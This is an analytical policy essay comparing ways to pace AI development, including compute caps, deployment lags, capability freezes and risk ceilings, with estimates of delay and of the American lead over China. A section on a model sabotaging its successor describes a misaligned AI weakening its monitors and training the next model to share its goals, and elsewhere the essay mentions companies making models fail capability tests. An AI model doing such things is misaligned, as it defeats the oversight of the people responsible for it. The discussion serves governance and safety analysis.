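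Another of the model's assumptions, that all training is one continuous run, probably makes the slowdown look too small. Developers sometimes have to start again from scratch, for instance to change an AI system's architecture, and this takes far longer with a tenth of the chips.

The estimated slowdown depends heavily on whether training is counted as a yearly flow. A company that finds a better training method still has to train a model with it. A simpler calculation multiplies all the compute ever used for training by today's software efficiency, which treats every new idea as if it also improved old training runs. In that calculation, losing nine-tenths of the chips slows progress by only about half or less.

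### From a slowdown to a delay

The developers in that comparison never get more chips. Under a share cap, they would get more as the fleet grew, which limits how long the cap can delay their progress. If the fleet doubles every six months, a developer under a 15% cap is back at its old amount of research compute after about 13 months. It then has the chips it would have had on the first day without a cap, as well as the slower progress it made during those 13 months. From there it can follow the path it would have taken without the cap, at most 13 months late. At Li's slower rate of fleet growth, the maximum delay is about a year and a half.

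The actual delay is shorter than the limit, since the developer isn't standing still. Gan provides a formula for it. If a milestone was due t₀ months after the cap began, it arrives after t months, where

2^(t/12) = 1 + (2^(t₀/12) − 1) ÷ m

Here m is the capped pace as a fraction of the uncapped pace at the same date and capability. The formula uses 12 because, under the square-root relationship, research capacity doubles every 12 months when compute doubles every six. It holds no matter how much research speeds up as models improve, because the capped and uncapped paths pass through the same models. In Gan's example, halving the research share at the start of an 18-month takeoff delays its end by 4.1 months. Without compute growth, the delay would be 7.5 months.

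For the 15% cap, m is √(15/64), or 0.48. The table also shows the steeper relationship derived above, in which the same cut slows progress by a factor of 3.2.

| Milestone due after | Delay, square root | Delay, steeper relationship |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 18 months | 9 months | 11 months |
| 36 months | 11 months | 12 months |

Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay fits these figures well, provided the intelligence explosion wasn't due within the first few months. The two relationships give similar results because fleet growth soon undoes most of the cut under either. More than half of the time gained over 18 months comes from the first six, which illustrates AI Futures Project's complaint that a constant-share cap produces most of its delay at low capability levels.

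A much lower cap would add only a limited delay. If the fleet doubles every six months, each halving of the cap adds at most six months, so even a 5% cap would delay development by at most about 22 months. The delay from an absolute ceiling has no such limit, because research compute stays capped however much the fleet grows. For comparison, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that a 60-day deployment lag would delay superintelligence by 126 days in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model.

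These calculations assume that the cap doesn't change how many chips companies buy. The delay would be longer if companies bought fewer chips because they could use only 15% of them for research, and shorter if they bought more to raise their allowance.

### Capping agents alone

A cap on research inference alone would let a developer run as many experiments as before. The cap's effect would depend on how much an extra agent adds when the number of chips for experiments is fixed. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, extra coding labour by itself can raise research effort at most 15-fold, however many agents a company runs. When a company is close to that ceiling, its agents mostly wait for chips to test their ideas, so removing half of them would change little.

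A company could also reduce the effect of a narrow cap by moving chips. If it already divides its chips well between agents and experiments, an extra chip is about equally useful for either, so moving a few per cent of the agents' chips to experiments would barely slow its research.

A deep cut would cost more, especially if agents were using many of the chips. Suppose that research effort is

agents^a × experiments^(1−a)

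where a is the share of research compute that the company chose to give its agents. Leave human staff out, cut the agents tenfold and move all the freed chips to experiments.

| Agents' share of research compute before the cap | Research effort left after the cut |
|---|---|
| 10% | 87% |
| 50% | 44% |

The first row is closer to the present. A rough estimate for August 2026 is that agents used at most about 5% of OpenAI's compute, or about a tenth of its research compute if research still used half the total. A narrow cap would therefore slow development only a little now, even if it removed nine out of ten agents. It would slow development much more once agents used half the research chips, unless the legislature had already relied on the cap to keep them from reaching that share.

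### Whether labour can replace experiments

How much agents matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If the elasticity is above one, the two are substitutes, and more labour can make up for missing experiments. Agents might, for instance, design experiments more carefully or learn the same thing from smaller ones. If the elasticity is below one, the two are complements, and extra agents run out of useful things to do.

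Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As chips become cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace staff with chips will buy many more chips per employee. If wages double relative to the price of compute and research compute per employee rises fourfold, the elasticity is two.

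The first calculation gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which means that they are strong substitutes. The second measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, because a given amount of compute allows fewer such experiments as models grow. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

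The data can't settle which version is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's research compute was the larger of the two that year, with final training runs accounting for only a tenth of it. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't change the elasticity, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

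The same assumption causes a worse problem in the second version, which controls for training compute. Because research compute is fixed at a third of training compute, the regression partly explains a quantity with itself, so its close fit is weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong because it in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. They also assume that AI did none of the research labour before 2025, so both estimates are based on human staff and may not apply to AI agents.

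The effect of a cap would still depend a great deal on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. Whitfill and Wu show that if they are substitutes, software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If they are complements, it could keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. But in that case research would have accelerated without limit even with a constant human staff, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

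In GovAI's October paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli distinguishes the share of AI research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. With fixed compute and human labour, progress can keep accelerating only if both improve quickly. Tadepalli estimates that the first is probably rising fast enough and that the second is rising at close to the minimum rate needed. Acceleration sustains itself in 49% of the paper's simulations.

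That estimate leaves out the compute needed for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* says this compute could be a strong complement to research labour, and so hold back progress, but leaves the question to future work. If experiments are a serious bottleneck, 49% is too high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues, by contrast, that a shortage of compute would not stop a software intelligence explosion until its late stages.

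A regulator can choose between a narrow cap and a broad one without resolving this disagreement. A cap has to cover the agents if they can replace experiments, and the experiments if they can't. A limit on all capability research works in either case, though it delays progress less if the few agents that remain can do without most of the experiments.

### What small experiments can discover

Evidence from past research suggests that caps would slow development much less, since about half of the discoveries behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and estimated the speed of the hardware. A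 cap on total operations, set at the number used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, would also have excluded only about half of the discoveries.

Some famous ideas needed very little computing power. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 running at half its peak 16-bit speed could perform in less than a day. Nine of the 36 improvements required a negligible number of operations, often because they do the same mathematics faster and can be checked without training a whole model. They can still require many chips at once. ZeRO, a method of spreading training across chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

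Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This can be consistent with a sixfold slowdown, because Barnett's figures show whether someone could have made a discovery at all under a limit, while the slowdown estimates concern how fast a large company makes the next one.

With the fleet OpenAI had at the end of 2025, a 15% cap would leave the company about 260,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run more than 30,000 eight-chip experiments at once. With 64% of the fleet, it could run about 139,000. The company could still run any one of these small experiments under the cap, but it would have to choose about a quarter of them.

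Published experiments are also mostly the ones that worked. Barnett's totals omit failed attempts and much of the later testing at larger scale. If a company tries a hundred ideas for each one it keeps, an eight-chip discovery takes 800 chips' worth of work. The company then needs more compute to train a better model using what it discovered. The cap would also reduce that part of progress, which the study doesn't cover.

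Caps could also slow AI development even less than the study implies. Researchers with few chips would abandon unpromising experiments sooner and look for ideas that take little computing power to test. Barnett also excludes post-training, where experiments may have needed less computing power, at least before companies began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

The number of operations needed for a discovery has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding discoveries that needed negligible computation, while the speed of the hardware has grown about 2.1-fold. On those trends, the median discovery in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. That would make it much harder to do useful research in a cluster small enough to escape inspection under the MIRI draft. But 1,000 chips would be less than half a per cent of OpenAI's allowance under a 15% cap.

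### When compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues predict delays much longer than a year, but from a different restriction. They measure progress by the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In their model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, because the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and algorithms improve only through experiments. Because ideas become harder to find, efficiency can keep growing at the same percentage each year only if compute for experiments keeps growing too. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

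Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model, which predicts that the horizon rises by a fixed percentage for each 1% increase in compute. They used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families because the AI models within each family differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. A single slope fitted the 30 data points fairly well, explaining about 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks. The largest AI models levelled off somewhat, and the researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

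They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, agents that complete month-long tasks 50% of the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that complete them 80% of the time are delayed by seven years.

Those delays are so long because the growth rate stays lower year after year. A share cap would cut research compute only once and then let it grow as fast as the fleet. In this model, the resulting delay eventually equals the time the fleet takes to grow enough to make up the cut. OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate, doubling about every seven months, so the cut from 64% to 15% would delay the horizon by about 15 months. A fixed ceiling would be far more severe, because research compute would stop growing. Progress would continue, but each doubling of the horizon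 would take longer than the last.

The model leaves out labour, but the result still holds in an appendix that adds human researchers, provided labour growth slows along with compute growth. If labour kept growing at its old rate, the horizon's growth would slow less. Agents make continued labour growth more likely, since a company can run more of them on the same chips every year.

### Slowing research or paying for safety

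A delay reduces danger only if people use the time well, and a regulator could also move computing power to safety research without delaying AI development. Gan compares these options in a model of one lab, covering the 18 months between the full automation of coding and AI that dominates the best human experts. The lab starts by using 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers.

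In Gan's model, danger comes partly from each month a capable AI system is in use and partly from each step to a more capable one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. At full speed, the lab has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from an AI Futures Project example. The regulator may reduce the services customers receive over the 18 months by up to 11.5%, or about two months' worth.

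If the regulator uses that allowance to move customers' compute to safety research, moving more of it early than late, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, and every capability still arrives on its original date. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the rule that moves only customers' compute reduces it to 14%.

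Slower research lets safety researchers learn more before each new capability arrives. But the lab also spends longer with each dangerous model, and its customers wait longer for the finished system and for the chips the lab no longer needs for research. The rule limits how much customers can lose, and taking their chips directly improves safety more for the same loss.

This result depends heavily on how productive safety research is. Gan set its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. AI Futures Project gave the 40% as an example of what a regime based on safety cases might achieve, and Gan chose to treat it as the effect of a pause. In the model, raising the share of computing power used for safety research from 5% to 15% speeds up learning by only about 36%. But safety knowledge in the model never goes out of date, so the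 early gains keep reducing danger until the end.

The comparison deserves less weight from readers who doubt that today's safety research will apply to much more capable systems. Cuts to capability research also become more attractive if the regulator may impose larger losses on customers. If the allowed losses are tripled, taking chips for safety from capability research requires a smaller sacrifice than the alternative, however many chips customers could use later.

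Under a 15% cap, a company could give all the chips the cap frees to customers, or it could give half of them to safety research. In Gan's model, both choices delay AI development by the same amount, but the chance of catastrophe is higher if customers get all the chips.

### The American lead over China

A cap that applied only in the United States would give Chinese developers time to catch up. AI Futures Project puts the American lead in capabilities at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to close the gap if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training on the outputs of American models). A cap that delayed American companies by a year would seem to eliminate that lead.

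But American companies would still make progress under a cap. If they advance at a fraction r of China's speed, China would need 12 ÷ (1 − r) months to close a gap that it could close in 12 months if they stopped.

The value of r depends on who has how many chips. Parrack's nine-to-one estimate of the American advantage in compute covers whole countries, but China could concentrate its chips in fewer companies. One leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, which matches the square-root relationship. Cutting the American lab's research compute 4.3-fold would leave it with about 82% as much as the Chinese lab, if both labs had used the same share of their compute for research before the cut.

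| Situation | American speed relative to Chinese | Time for China to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap, American lab has 3.5 times the compute | 91% | More than 10 years |
| 15% cap, Chinese project has equal compute | 48% | About 2 years |
| American development stops | 0% | 1 year |

With the steeper relationship, the first two times fall to about 7 years and 1.5 years. The 10-year and 7-year figures are not literal forecasts, because they depend on both fleets growing at the same rate and China's speed staying constant. The second row covers one of the objections Parrack considers, that China might pool its chips in one project while American companies remain separate. This case is pessimistic because China would need a pool as large as the fleet of America's leading lab.

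The supply of chips could change these figures in either direction. In an older forecast, AI Futures Project expected the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to still be behind in 2027 and 2028, making expensive, less advanced chips. If so, the American advantage in compute should last through a year-long cap. Anthropic described a less favourable scenario for 2028, in which the United States fails to tighten export controls and Chinese companies catch up to the frontier. In that scenario, a cap would do the United States much more harm.

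Copying makes the outcome harder to predict. Chinese developers could advance faster than their own research allows as long as they have better American models to distil and American algorithms to steal. A cap would give them less to copy, so China would slow down too. Parrack points out that a lead has little value if another country can steal a model's weights overnight, and that American companies aren't on track to protect themselves against a state. AI Futures Project thinks that slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security could even leave the United States with a larger lead when AI becomes superhuman.

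Parrack also argues that a steadier pace might not slow development much, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. That is a fair point about a mild slowdown, but avoiding such delays can't make up for research that runs two or three times slower.

Even with a narrower lead in research, the United States would have far more AI to use than China. If China put half its chips into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as many chips left as China for its economy and armed forces. Whether that matters more than having the best model depends on the size of the gap in capability. Having 17 times as many agents might outweigh a rival's one-month lead, but perhaps not a lead that lets the rival's agents reliably break into American systems.

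A cap that preserves the American lead might still not last long enough to make AI safe. AI Futures Project expects domestic pacing to gain at most a year or so. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is far too short for that without an international agreement. AI Futures Project would have American companies speed up again if China seemed about to overtake them. To follow that plan, the government would need a good estimate of how far behind China is, but the current estimate ranges from four to eight months.

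## Limiting compute or limiting which models do research

A developer under a compute cap can still use its newest model for research, as long as its total computing use stays under the cap. Three rival proposals do not limit the number of research chips. A deployment lag makes a developer wait a set time before using a new model for AI research. A capability freeze bars all models above a set capability level from that research. A risk ceiling lets research continue only while outside assessors judge it safe enough.

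### Research with older models

In August, AI Futures Project suggested that only models whose training ended at least nine months earlier should be allowed to conduct or assist AI research. Under that rule, a company doing research in December 2026 could use only models that had finished training by March. The most extreme version would ban all use of AI in AI research.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, 2026) gives an alternative definition, under which a company may use any model no more capable than the ones it had nine months ago. Suppose a company trains a new model that matches its March model at a tenth of the running cost. A rule based on age would forbid the new model. A rule based on capability would allow it, and the company could run ten times as many agents on the same chips. But age is easier to check, because the auditor needs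 only a date.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong by annawang (2026), describes how a shorter wait could work. During training, the developer would regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and file a hash of each one (a short fingerprint of its exact parameters) with an auditor. Until the wait ended, the developer could use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because faults that involve large groups of agents, long tasks or memory take longer to find.

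The developer could keep training the model in the meantime. If the rule stopped training too, developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and unused improvements in algorithms would pile up. The auditor could release one named checkpoint early in an emergency, such as when a harmful model was already doing damage and a corrected one could stop it.

AI Futures Project suggests using a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to set the level of a capability freeze. It thinks the United States could maintain a freeze on its own only at a fairly high level, presumably because Chinese developers would otherwise overtake American ones.

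OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made a related proposal to limit which models companies train at all. Developers would agree not to push perplexity below a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number usually means a more capable model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a simple version would be good but worse than other ways of pacing. A company could get around the limit, for instance, by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly. Pachocki acknowledges other problems, including that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements made after pretraining.

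### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive argued in September that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and thinks companies can build it safely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

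One of the essay's five principles for legislation is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's description of the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", a reference to the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. A state could probably require a longer wait, since Amodei wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei on this point with approval.

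Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For two weeks after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. As worded, the commitment lets the company use the model for safety research or to serve customers during that time. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

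Critics found two weeks far too short. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wants the driver to stop. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the offer to slowing down to 85. Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an agreement with China.

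Anthropic separately delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh notes. This will probably postpone new capabilities by less than that, because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and use the improved methods when pretraining starts.

### How much a wait delays progress

Gould and Bostock calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Both delays are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain in his September essay. They are small because research continues with the best model that has completed its wait, and that model is only slightly behind the newest one.

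Suppose a company's current model needs six months to develop the next one, and each new model does research twice as fast as the one before. If the company must wait two months before using a new model for research, it finishes the first new model in month 6 but keeps using the old one until month 8. By then the old model has done a third of the work on the second generation. The new model does the rest in two months, so the second generation arrives in month 10 instead of month 9.

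| New model | Finished in month, no wait | Two-month wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 14 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 15 | 21.8 |
| 6 | 11.8 | 15.8 | 23.3 |

By the sixth generation, the two-month wait has delayed the company by about four months and the nine-month wait by more than eleven. A 14-day wait would delay it by about a month, and a 90-day wait by a little over five months. The results for 14 days and two months are close to Gould and Bostock's, partly by luck, because the delay depends on how many generations one counts. If the company stopped all research during each wait, the two-month rule would delay it by ten months.

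Without a wait, this imaginary company would finish an unlimited number of generations before month 12. Any wait prevents that. With a two-month wait, for example, the speed of research in any two-month period is limited by the best model that existed when the period began. The nine-month wait also delays the sixth model by about as long as Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap to delay an intelligence explosion. The example overstates the effect of a wait by ignoring shortages of chips for experiments, which would make better agents less useful, so a wait would slow research less. But it also understates the effect by assuming that the company may use its current best model from the start, whereas a strict nine-month rule would take that model away on the first day.

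### When each rule slows research

In the example, a lag slows research only a little at first, and more as models get better at research. If new models did not speed up research at all, the lag would not slow it. AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because the lag slows development most if progress is fast and therefore dangerous. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept the rule because they expect it to have little effect. Unlike IFP's plan, a lag takes effect without officials having to notice that a company has crossed a threshold.

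A cap slows research immediately. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's estimate that AI already makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If nine-month-old models would make it 1.3 times as fast, which is a guess, a lag would slow Anthropic to about three-quarters of its present pace. By the square-root relationship, the 15% cap would slow a developer to about half its present pace. If Tadepalli is right that AI contributes less to this speedup, a lag would slow research even less today.

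The order could reverse later. Suppose the newest models come to speed up research tenfold and nine-month-old ones only threefold. A lag would then leave the company with 30% of its unrestricted pace, a freeze at today's level would leave it with 17%, and the cap would still leave it with about half. That is a reason to prefer a lag or a freeze if extra time is most valuable late, when capable models can help with safety research. The cap gains some time at once, which is a reason to prefer it if a government seems unlikely to keep a rule in place for years.

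### A ceiling on risk

AI Futures Project would ideally regulate the risk of an AI takeover directly. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give each of them employee-level access to the AI companies. The assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period lead to an irreversible takeover, and the regulator would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company. A company whose average exceeded a ceiling would have to reduce the risk before it continued.

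The group's example ceiling is about 1% per month for each company. It comes from the example that Gan borrowed, an 18-month takeoff in which good regulation cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance that at least one of them causes a takeover is:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) = 42%

But 18 months is how long the takeoff would last without regulation. If the ceiling slowed it to 30 months, the same 1% would add up to about 60%, so the limit would have to be nearer 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. The total also depends heavily on the assessors' accuracy. If they judged the risk to be 1% when it was 3%, the total for three companies would reach 81% in 18 months.

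AI Futures Project admits that its 1% ceiling is enormously high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Even so, a company might struggle to stay below the ceiling. It might need plans for what to do if a training run produces a more capable model than expected, or if it catches a model trying to get unmonitored access to its data centre. Assessors would also have to believe that managers would follow those plans.

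Under a risk ceiling, a company could progress faster by becoming safer. For example, it might adopt a method that uses ten times as much compute but lets people read the model's reasoning, or run more monitors on its agents. A cap or a lag doesn't reward such changes with faster progress. AI Futures Project therefore rated a well-run risk ceiling above both in August, though it warned that companies would press assessors for lenient estimates. It also thought a ceiling on near-term risk might give companies too little reason to fund long-term safety research.

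By the end of November, Westover was arguing on the same group's blog against relying on safety cases now. Westover compares them to planning to brake only near the edge of a cliff, which is unwise even if the driver knows where the edge is, because the brakes may work less well than expected. Someone could also steal a company's algorithms and misuse them even if the company never deployed a dangerous model. A ceiling that covers everything a company does could include the danger of theft, but it would still require numbers that nobody knows how to produce. METR's report on risk at the AI companies, one of the most thorough outside assessments so far, gives no numerical estimate of the danger.

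### A model that sabotages its successor

A misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could use its access to research to weaken the systems that monitor it or train the next model to share its goals. A cap does little to prevent this, because the newest model could still write the code that trains its successor, and a single agent with access to that code might be enough. The cap helps indirectly, since fewer agents are easier to supervise and the company could use some of the freed chips to run monitors.

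A nine-month lag keeps the newest model away from that code while people test the model. If the company sells the model in the meantime, millions of customers may notice problems before the model does any research. AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap", because companies usually use models internally before releasing them. The older models that do the research are weaker and so presumably worse at hiding sabotage.

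This protection is temporary. If nine months of testing don't reveal a model's bad goals, the model gets access to research anyway, and Anthropic's two weeks allow much less testing. A freeze doesn't expire, but it protects only if the level is below the point at which a model could sabotage research undetected, and nobody knows exactly where that point is. Under a risk ceiling, assessors who caught a model trying to influence its successor could insist that the company withdraw the model until the problem was fixed. If they missed the attempt, they would estimate the risk as low and the model could keep working.

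### What auditors would need

The logs that Larsen and Dean propose for a cap would also help enforce a lag, because they record which model performed each piece of inference. An auditor could search the company's internal jobs for models that are too new, then read the transcripts to see whether the work was AI research. Entries for experiments don't list a model, so the auditor would have to follow the pointers back to the agents that launched them. A freeze would also require testing every model's capabilities, and a company could try to make its models fail the tests. For a risk ceiling, the assessors would need to see almost everything.

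A lag still requires accounting for all the company's chips because, as Lifland points out, the company could run the forbidden model on undeclared ones. A lag may be more sensitive to hidden chips than a cap. If OpenAI had hidden 1% of its fleet at the end of 2025, its true share of research compute could have been about one percentage point higher than it reported. At the conversion rates used earlier, those same chips could run between 3,500 and 350,000 agents built on a forbidden model. The agents could plan experiments for older models to carry out on declared chips.

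As under a cap, staff could also use a new model through the company's public product or buy access to a rival's. Lifland and Dean distinguish a lag on internal use alone from a uniform lag that also delays release to customers. A uniform lag would close this loophole, but customers would wait nine months for every model and the public would no longer get an early look at new models.

Exemptions are another weak point. AI Futures Project would like to let new models do testing, safety research and monitoring, unless this made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. But a new model on a "safety" project could produce training data or methods that the older research models then used. The group suggests allowing safety research only on the compute whose results a company must publish, which would at least let outsiders see what the new model had produced.

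A company can also get more from its old models without breaking the rule by running more copies, running them for longer on each task, or giving them better tools. A plain lag also allows it to make up for the weaker models by moving chips from serving customers to research.

### The exchange with Hubinger

In November, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that blocking internal deployment is a better way to pace AI than moving compute away from research. Lifland and Dean published their comparison on 24 November, partly in response. They rate caps as similarly good or slightly better, but think it is very possible they will change their minds.

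The two sides were partly answering different questions. Hubinger mostly discussed blocking deployment as part of a system of risk assessments, whereas Lifland and Dean compared a cap and a lag as standalone rules. Hubinger's choice makes good sense in that system. If assessors distrust a particular model, barring it from research removes the threat, while a cut in chips would leave fewer copies of it doing research. A standalone lag bars trustworthy and untrustworthy models for the same length of time, which weakens that advantage.

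Leaving politics aside, Lifland and Dean would combine a cap, which brings an immediate slowdown, with a lag or freeze, which has longer-term and structural benefits. The combination also makes each rule harder to get around. In the formula used earlier for the labour of research agents, L = C × a × q, a cap limits the compute (C) and a lag holds back the usefulness of each token (q). If only one rule applies, a company can compensate with better models under a cap or more chips under a lag. Under both rules, its main way to get more labour would be to make the permitted models need less compute to run, which raises a.

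If one rule turns out to be much easier to pass, Lifland and Dean would push for that one. A waiting period already has some support, since Anthropic has adopted one and its chief executive wants it in law. But a law requiring a 60-day wait would gain about four months in Gould and Bostock's model, a third of what Larsen and Dean expect from their cap.
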